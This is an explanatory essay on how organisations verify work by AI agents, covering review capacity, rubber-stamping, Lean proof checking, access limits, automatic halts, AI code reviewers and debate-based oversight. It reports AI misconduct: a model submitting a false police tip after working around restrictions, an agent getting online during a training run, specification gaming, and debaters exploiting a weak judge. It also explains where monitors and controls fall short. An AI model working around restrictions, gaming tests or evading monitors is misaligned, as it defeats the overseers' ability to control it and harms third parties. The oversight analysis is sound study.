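Woodruff, who writes about software design, had claimed two days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp the extra code. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper and now describes review as a safeguard that works under a heavy load. He still has reservations, because firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports can miss the outages that matter most.

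A firm eventually runs out of people to move into review. In a 2026 survey of developers, the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. If that developer spent a full 40-hour week on review, capacity would rise to between four and almost seven times its current level, well short of the fortyfold increase in the example. Hiring helps less than it seems to, because in Chen and Stratton's data people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to get to know it.

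The survey is part of a study that describes the same pressure from the reviewer's side. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most chosen because they reviewed unusually many changes. They then surveyed 2,590 developers there, most of whom used AI. The table shows answers from those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted programming.

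| Experience in code review | More than before AI | Less than before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| A change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
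| Colleagues accepted a change before the reviewer got to it | 19% | 14% |

The last difference isn't statistically significant, which fits Chen and Stratton's finding that firms haven't generally abandoned review. More worryingly, about 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less carefully than they wanted. One interviewee said that lots of people rubber-stamp, and another complained that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

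These answers are consistent with longer reviews and more comments. A reviewer can spend the same time per line as last year and still do a worse job if the faults are subtler and the author can't answer questions. Newman and colleagues' response rate was only 9%, and developers who struggle with review may have been more willing to take part. Chen and Stratton's records don't depend on anyone's memory or mood, but they can't show whether a reviewer understood the change she approved.

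The interviews also show a problem for triage. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who had written it, and would read less closely when a colleague's work was usually sound. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get, because he can't tell how much of it the author has looked at. Many developers used AI tools to help with reviewing, but they were no less likely than other developers to find the volume difficult. Of the respondents who described how they used these tools, only 13% used them to choose which pull requests to read first.

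Osmani cites less reassuring figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams used AI more. Pull requests accepted without review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. He also doesn't give the starting level, so the share of unreviewed changes could have gone from 3% to 4% or from 30% to 39%. Teams that differ in their use of AI may also differ in other ways, and Chen and Stratton's comparison deals with this better. Still, the Faros figures are a reason to doubt that every company copes as well as the ones Chen and Stratton studied.

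*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that large gains in writing code shrink before the software reaches users, and attributes this to human bottlenecks. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In economists' standard formula for this, with equal weight on AI and human effort, doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 40 raises output by only 26%, because by then output depends almost entirely on human effort.

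### Google DeepMind's 88%

A fortyfold rise in output is still hypothetical at most companies, perhaps because AI agents need people to steer them. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). As long as agents need this help, human attention limits how much work gets written as well as how much gets checked.

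Someone who has steered a change knows what it was for, which would help her review it. But segregation of duties requires a reviewer who is independent of the change, and she isn't. The 88% therefore measures human involvement and doesn't show how many changes a second person reviewed properly.

The volume of changes to review can become unmanageable even if people do no more steering. About 120 of every 1,000 changes needed no steering. If agents made ten times as many of those and the number of steered changes stayed at 880, the total would be 2,080, and reviewers would have about twice as much to read.

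### When approving without looking is sensible

A conscientious superior may have good reason to rubber-stamp a subordinate's work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains why. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior can keep formal authority but lose real authority if her subordinate knows much more than she does.

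In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she isn't and he is, he recommends the project that he prefers, and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The chance that the subordinate in effect decides is therefore

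(1 − E) × e

Suppose a subordinate is informed 90% of the time (e = 0.9). If the superior investigates thoroughly and E is 0.8, he decides 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If she has so much to approve that E falls to 0.1, he decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. She has the same formal authority and signs the same form in both cases.

How much this costs her depends on how far his interests match hers. Let B be the value to her of the project she would choose, and let α be the fraction of that value she gets on average from the one he would choose. Before counting her own effort, she can expect

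E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If B is 100 and the subordinate is loyal (α = 0.8), the overload that cuts E from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the superior's expected value from about 94 to 75, a loss of about a fifth. If the subordinate is disloyal (α = 0.2), the same fall in E reduces it from about 84 to 26, a loss of more than two-thirds.

By the same formula, she gains (1 − αe) × B by becoming informed instead of leaving the matter to him. With α at 0.8, that is 60 if he is informed half the time and 28 if he is informed 90% of the time. So it makes sense for a superior to investigate less as her subordinate gets better at the job, even if she has no more work than before. Replacing a mediocre agent with an excellent one gives her a reason to stop reading closely, but how good a reason depends on how accurately she has estimated α.

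Aghion and Tirole assume that the project the subordinate prefers never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, so approving blindly makes sense in their model. An agent that deletes another team's files to free storage breaks this assumption, and a superior who can't rule out such actions should sometimes refuse work she doesn't understand.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects to have his way puts more effort into finding good projects, so a superior gains something by interfering less. They conclude that, in a sense, the best-run organizations always work in a state of overload. An AI agent has no obvious need of this encouragement, and will presumably investigate as thoroughly for a manager who often overrules it. If so, one thing that made overloaded managers tolerable with human staff doesn't apply to agents.

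### What an approval rate can show

A signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer checked the work. Agents that ask before running a command make it easy to count how often people approve, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping because most requests may deserve approval.

Suppose 5 in every 100 requests should be refused. A user who judges every request correctly approves 95% of them and stops every bad one. A user who pays no attention and refuses 5% at random also approves 95%, but stops only one bad request in 20 on average. If the agent improves until only one request in 100 is bad, the careful user's approval rate rises to 99%, even though she is just as careful as before.

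To tell the two users apart, an organization has to know which requests were bad. It could have an expert review a random sample of approved requests, or insert a few harmless requests that anyone paying attention would refuse. It could also measure how long people take to approve requests, since nobody understands a long command in half a second. A test like this would have revealed that Timothy Lee approved Claude Code's commands without knowing what many of them were for, which his approval rate alone could not show.

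### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the mismatch in speed to become the main limit on what an economy gains from AI. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because verification depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify therefore keeps growing.

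Suppose an agent's work on a task costs $100 and that cost halves every year, while checking the work always costs $20. Checking is a sixth of the total cost at first. After five years, the work costs about $3 and checking is about 86% of the total, so anyone trying to cut costs will look for savings in checking.

Whether a firm checks then depends on who bears the loss from a fault. If 2% of tasks go wrong and each failure costs the firm $500, the firm expects to lose $10 per task without checking, so it saves money by skipping the $20 check. If each failure also costs other people $1,000, the total expected loss is $30 per task, and a check that catches every fault would save more than it costs. Catalini and colleagues think cheap automation will put more and more tasks in this position, where deploying unverified work is rational for the firm but harmful overall. They favor liability rules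 that make firms pay for such losses.

Their account fits the order in which people took up AI. The first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. It also fits the longer queues at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, though those firms mostly kept checking.

The assumption that verification stays tied to human time is more doubtful. People already leave some checks to machines, such as running a program's tests or comparing two sets of accounts, and these cost less as computing gets cheaper. Tools can also shorten the checking that people still do. In a survey of developers by Newman and colleagues, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower. Catalini and colleagues themselves call for investment in such tools, but warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

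So verification probably has two parts, and the effort each requires will change differently. Confirming that work meets a stated requirement can come to take very little effort. Deciding whether the requirement was right, and whether the work serves the purpose behind it, still takes somebody's time. About 71% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said their reviewing had already shifted toward questions of design and intent. If the effort needed for these judgments shrinks as well, the model's pessimistic conclusion won't hold.

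Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. In their simulation, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff points out that a company can try for the larger figure by making review faster, with smaller changes and better tests, or by making it look faster, with automatic approvals and targets for time to acceptance. Approval times fall in both cases, and it may take months to find out which the company has done.

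### The false police tip

Some actions take effect before anyone can review them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

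Anyone at Anthropic who read Claude's false tip and knew that a model had made it up would have seen the problem at once, without any expertise. But the company took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic described the impact of all the incidents together as minimal.

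When a fault goes unnoticed for two months, a fast worker produces many more items in the meantime than a slow one. Over about 43 working days, the original team in the example would have produced 2,150 more items, while the team with agents would have produced 86,000, any of which might repeat the mistake. After finding the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

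## Checks that do not need an equally capable checker

Cutting off a model's internet access, as Anthropic did after the false police tip, works even if nobody understands what the model is doing. Several other controls also do, either because the worker's answer is easy to check or because the limit holds whatever the worker is trying to do.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. A person who tries the prime numbers in order fails 23 times before reaching 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't have to know how to look for factors or trust the person who found them. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but finding the factors is so hard that some widely used encryption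 relies on that difficulty.

The P versus NP problem, the best-known open problem in computer science, is the question of whether finding a solution must sometimes be harder than checking one. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow informally describes P = NP as the notion that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable". Most researchers think this is false. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence that it is false at 96%.

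Multiplying two proposed factors always exposes a wrong pair, even if the worker is far more capable than the checker, and it takes so little work that every pair can be checked. Some ordinary controls come close to this, such as comparing Madoff's statements with the depository's records. Such checks also help researchers. In November 2026, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, an open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified the argument.

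A checker can confirm a number's proposed factors by multiplying them, but one multiplication can't show that a number is prime. The claim that a program has no faults is similarly hard to confirm, because a single fault disproves it but ten successful tests don't prove it.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a checker with limited abilities can settle some claims of this kind by questioning a much more powerful prover. The checker chooses its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them.

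Suppose the checker is colorblind and holds two balls that look identical to her. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colors differ, he is right every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and the chance that he guesses right 20 times in a row is

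(1/2)^20 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. She still can't see the difference, but she now has good reason to believe that it exists. The method fails if he can see the coin.

The same approach works for calculations that the checker could never do. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Fortnow and colleagues showed how a checker with little computing power can test a prover's claim about the permanent of a matrix, a number calculated from a table with as many rows as columns. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Larger matrices have many more products to add up. A standard shortcut finds the determinant of a matrix with n rows in about n³ steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n. With 30 rows, that is 27,000 steps for the determinant and about a billion for the permanent.

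The prover must support the claimed value with a formula. If the value is wrong, the formula must be wrong too, and two different simple formulas agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. The checker picks a point at random and asks the prover to justify the formula's value there, which involves a slightly smaller matrix. A prover who lies at one step almost always has to lie again at the next, until the matrix is small enough for the checker to do the calculation herself. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

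These guarantees apply only to claims with an exact mathematical form, which excludes a claim such as "this factory is a good investment." Researchers have adapted the idea to ordinary language by having AI systems debate each other.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians had long suspected that the permanent has no shortcut like the determinant's. That is roughly what the conjecture VP ≠ VNP means, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude, and OpenAI released another later that day. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications grows at least as fast as

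exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant c. The power of n on the right keeps growing, so the number eventually overtakes n², n³ and every other fixed power.

Both companies also released versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Lean rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. The Lean version of Claude's proof has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. A human referee would struggle to read that much with equal care, but Lean checks every line equally strictly. Aaronson says the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

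Lean can't confirm that the formal theorem is the one people meant, as 凤凰网 also points out. The conjecture is that for every polynomial, there is some size of matrix whose permanent takes more steps than the polynomial allows. If someone swapped the order of "for every" and "there is some", the formal theorem might be that for every size of matrix, there is some polynomial that allows too few steps. That is trivially true, and also true of the determinant, and Lean would accept a proof of it because the reasoning would be correct.

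Lean greatly reduces the skill a human checker needs, but someone still has to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. These are much shorter than the proof, and reading them requires knowledge of the subject but not the ability to find or even follow the proof.

A company can also announce more than its theorem establishes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortnow noted in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean. Lean had checked the theorem but not what OpenAI told reporters. The work the company then published was narrower than its announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

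Lean also does not check who came up with an argument. In August, OpenAI published ten other results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in the proofs.

### Limits that hold whatever the worker intends

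Most work can't be confirmed by multiplication or a Lean proof, but an organization can still limit what the worker can do, as Lee recommends. The table shows what people must judge under each limit and the drawbacks of each.

| Limit | What someone has to judge | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | What the task will need | The agent gets stuck, or has to ask, when it needs something else |
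| A separate copy for each task | Where one task ends and another begins | Each copy lacks what the others have learned |
| Spending cap | How much the organization can afford to lose | Large but legitimate purchases have to wait |
| Reversible changes | Whether a result is bad enough to undo | Storage and delay |
| Staged release | Whether the early results look normal | Most users wait longer for improvements |

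Least privilege, separate copies and spending caps don't require anyone to judge the work. Lee compares least privilege to an office key that opens only its owner's door. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules go further by running each copy of the agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that usually doesn't need to contain real user data.

Limiting an agent's access suits a narrow task such as fixing one bug. But an agent that has to find out why sales fell may need the sales records, the customers' emails and the website's code. Someone then has to choose between giving it access to all three and accepting a worse answer.

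A spending cap limits the loss even if the agent is much cleverer than the person who set the cap. If an agent can spend $500 a day and someone reviews the account once a week, the agent can lose at most $3,500 between reviews. But if the organization runs 40 copies and gives each its own cap, the possible loss is $140,000, so the cap has to apply to the total. It also has to cover commitments, because an agent can sign an expensive contract without spending anything that day.

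Making changes reversible helps an organization respond to a fault in time but doesn't help anyone recognize it. Changes also become harder to reverse when work moves quickly. At 2,000 items a day, a fault discovered after 30 days is followed by 60,000 later items, some of which may depend on it. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as sending a confidential file to a customer. An organization can hold such actions for a day so that they can still be canceled, but this gives up much of the agent's speed.

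In a staged release, people watch for symptoms instead of reading the work. Suppose a company has 100,000 users and first gives a new program to 1% of them for three days. If a fault affects one user in 1,000 each day, the chance that it shows up at least once is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

and it affects about 3 users instead of about 300. If the fault affects only one user in 100,000 each day, the chance falls to about 3%. A small trial also misses faults that appear only after a certain date or only at full scale. And users have to notice the symptom, which they will if the program crashes but probably won't if it slightly miscalculates their tax.

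### Trading too fast for people to supervise

Financial markets had to deal with machines that were faster than their supervisors well before anyone used AI agents. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program set its selling speed by how much others were trading, regardless of price. Automatic traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster.

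The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. During the crash, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

The safeguard worked without anyone knowing the cause of the crash, because it only had to react to a dangerous pattern of orders and prices. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, took almost five months to publish their joint analysis. In 2015, American authorities accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the curbs that followed the crash as an example of rules that catch up with a new danger. These curbs include circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price move.

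In November 2010, the SEC also adopted Rule 15c3-5, which it had proposed before the crash. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The checks must run before an order reaches the market, because a trade may be impossible to reverse.

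The rule was in force on August 1, 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its software. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the servers that sent orders to the market, and that no other technician checked the work. The server still ran old code, which was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request had been filled. Programmers had moved the part of the code that stopped the orders and never retested it.

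According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's system sent millions of orders while handling 212 small customer orders, and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't set them up as alerts and staff didn't generally review them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

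Knight already had a suitable limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected that limit to any automatic control on its overall exposure. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million within a second, so a working limit could have stopped the trading long before anyone understood the problem.

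Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC (2013) also faulted the company for not adequately reviewing whether its controls worked. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

An automatic halt also stops some activity that should continue. On an exchange, a short pause does little harm if the alarm was false. Halting software that runs a power station could be more dangerous than letting it continue, so engineers first have to design a safe way for it to stop.

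### How fast OpenAI can stop a job

AI companies now use automatic halts on their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers containment, monitoring and blocking safeguards. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

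OpenAI had been much slower on September 20. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

If someone had decided to stop the run when they acknowledged the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about 160. Noticing the problem and responding to the alert would have taken nearly all of that time, and the 35-second figure includes neither. Even 35 seconds is too long for some tasks. Knight's system, for example, averaged more than 50,000 trades every 35 seconds.

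### What tests and limits miss

The answer 1 × 8,633 would be correct if the factoring task didn't require both numbers to be greater than 1. Anyone would spot that gap, but a large program may have thousands of tests, and a worker who is better at finding gaps than the tests' author can exploit the ones the author missed. Specification gaming, which was common in Vaid's experiments, is therefore a problem even for checks that need no skill to run.

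Lee expects companies to expand their automated tests because coding agents are good at writing them. The added tests should catch more honest mistakes. But an agent that writes the tests for its own code can leave out a test the code would fail, so segregation of duties should apply to tests too.

Open-ended work usually has no easy test. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal work, where sorting requests by subject is easy to evaluate because it has clear right answers, but preparing a court filing is harder to evaluate because reasonable lawyers can disagree about strategy. They argue that AI would change the profession most if it took over tasks like preparing filings. A clerk or a program can still confirm that a filing cites real cases and meets the page limit, but these checks show little about whether the argument is good.

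Limits have a similar weakness, because someone has to foresee the harmful actions. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. A limit on length would have been trivial to add and wouldn't have required understanding the chatbot's replies, but Narayanan and Kapoor say its developers evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns.

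A list of permitted actions requires less foresight than a list of forbidden ones, because any action nobody thought of stays off-limits. It also makes the agent less useful, because many of those actions are harmless. Permitted actions can still do damage. Claude submitted the false police tip by sending a message through a public website, which many people would let an agent do.

Limits on access can fail against a capable agent, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. But the people who build and test a barrier have one advantage, since they can work on it before the agent starts and spend much longer on it.

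## Using AI systems to check AI workers

When tests and access limits can't establish whether work is sound, an organization can have another AI system review it. This can restore parity in speed and skill, because the checker reads as fast as the worker writes and, if it runs on an equally good model, has as much knowledge of the task. But the organization then has to assume that the checker is reliable and doesn't miss the same faults as the worker.

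Take the team whose agents produce 2,000 items a day, 20 of them faulty, while its reviewers can read only 50. Suppose an AI checker reads everything, flags 60% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. The reviewers then receive 12 real faults and about 40 false alarms, which is roughly what they can read in a day. If they recognize 70% of those faults and the organization acts on 90% of them in time, the chance of stopping a fault is

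0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.38

compared with 0.016 when they read 50 items at random. False alarms can easily undo this. If the checker wrongly flagged 10% of sound items, the reviewers would receive about 210 items a day, four times what they can read.

### Automated code review

OpenAI built its code reviewer with false alarms in mind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that reviews every pull request inside the company and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 a day for outside users. They let it miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments for which this value is as high as possible:

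chance of being right × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed fault wastes an hour, checking a reviewer's comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes. One with a 10% chance loses 8 minutes, and the break-even point is about 21%. If the missed fault would waste a whole working day, the break-even point falls to about 3%. A reviewer that comments on few enough possible faults to suit everyday code may therefore comment on too few in code that handles payments.

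Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex and 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues infer from this that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code. However, when they cut the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known faults fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. That test used only faults that people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewer detects faults that nobody has found yet.

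Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive reviewer, in which several agents look for bugs and others try to rule out false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, so reviewing 2,000 changes a day would cost around $40,000 a day. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem alone.

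Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure measures false alarms, and a reviewer that commented only on the most obvious faults would score just as well, so it doesn't measure how many faults were missed.

In March 2026, Anthropic still left every approval to a person. By October, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team that builds Claude Code let an automatic classifier decide whether a change needed approval from two people, one or none. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. For those changes, segregation of duties depends entirely on the AI reviewer.

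Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Between June and September, the number of accepted pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If accepted pull requests had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of undone changes would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The fall in the share is encouraging, but better code from newer models could also have caused it, and a team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem.

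Other companies are also moving toward using AI to check AI, but with less measurement. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organizations have AI coding agents review code that the same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…*, VentureBeat). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

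Among these organizations, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand. However, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail. About three-quarters always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, which catches false alarms but not faults the AI missed. Only 22% track how many defects reach users, so most have little way of knowing whether AI review works. AI review doesn't reliably ease reviewers' workload either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up.

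OpenAI has also begun to use AI to check agents' actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests to go beyond its isolated workspace. Previously, users had to approve such requests themselves or give the agent full access, the same choice Timothy Lee faced with Claude Code.

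### Non-experts with a model's help

A company that uses one good model to review another has a checker about as capable as the worker. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for methods for the harder case, where a weaker checker, human or AI, has to judge the work of a stronger system.

To test such a method, researchers need a weak checker and someone else who knows the right answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than a layperson but worse than an expert. The layperson supervises the model using the method under test, for example by questioning it, without the experts' help. The experts then score the result. If it comes close to what they would have achieved as supervisors, the method has made up for the layperson's lack of skill.

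*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. Someone who knows little about software development steers a model as it writes the requirements for a program, and an expert who was not involved judges the document. The design works only while some expert is better than the model at the task.

In an early experiment of this kind, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that part of the gain could have come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though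 they may have talked longer about the questions they found harder.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 70%, whether or not the person knows the answer. A person who follows the rule gets

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%

This beats the model even if the person can't judge its arguments. She corrects the model only where she already knew better, so the gain shrinks as the model learns what she knows.

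Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with 192 people, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was usually right. Someone who always agreed with it would score 75% but catch none of its errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

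In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A person who overrules a better system is more often wrong than right, unless she can recognize its mistakes.

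### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an attempt to let a weaker judge check stronger models. It draws on the same idea as interactive proofs. Two copies of a strong model receive opposite answers to a question. Each argues for its answer over several rounds and can attack what the other has said. A judge who knows less than either then picks a winner. The judge only has to decide which argument held up, without working out the answer independently. Developers can also reward the winner in training, which should favor honesty if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

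Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer that is right half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues summarize the results up to 2024. In 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about long texts. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and in 2024 the same arrangement helped weaker AI judges. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. So the early evidence that debate helps is stronger for judges who lack information about the case than for judges who lack skill.

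Two newer studies tested human judges on subjects they already had beliefs about. In one, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and were right 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across five experiments. Instead of hiding a text from the judges, they asked about technologies that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single model that argued for one side, and then chose again. The table also includes two of the AI judges, which started without an assigned belief.

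| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, one model arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Debate clearly improved people's accuracy, while hearing only one side did not. But accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, and individuals who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence of a real effect.

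Debate helped AI judges in some settings and hurt them in others. They started with much more knowledge than human judges, so they had less to gain, and GPT-5.2 was more accurate before any debate than human judges were after one. An organization that wants the most accurate verdict may therefore prefer an AI judge, even though debate helps human judges more.

Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which this training reduced reward hacking, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit a weak AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the case for using debate to produce honest systems also depends on assumptions about obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that their errors are hard to find.

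### How the odds change as the gap widens

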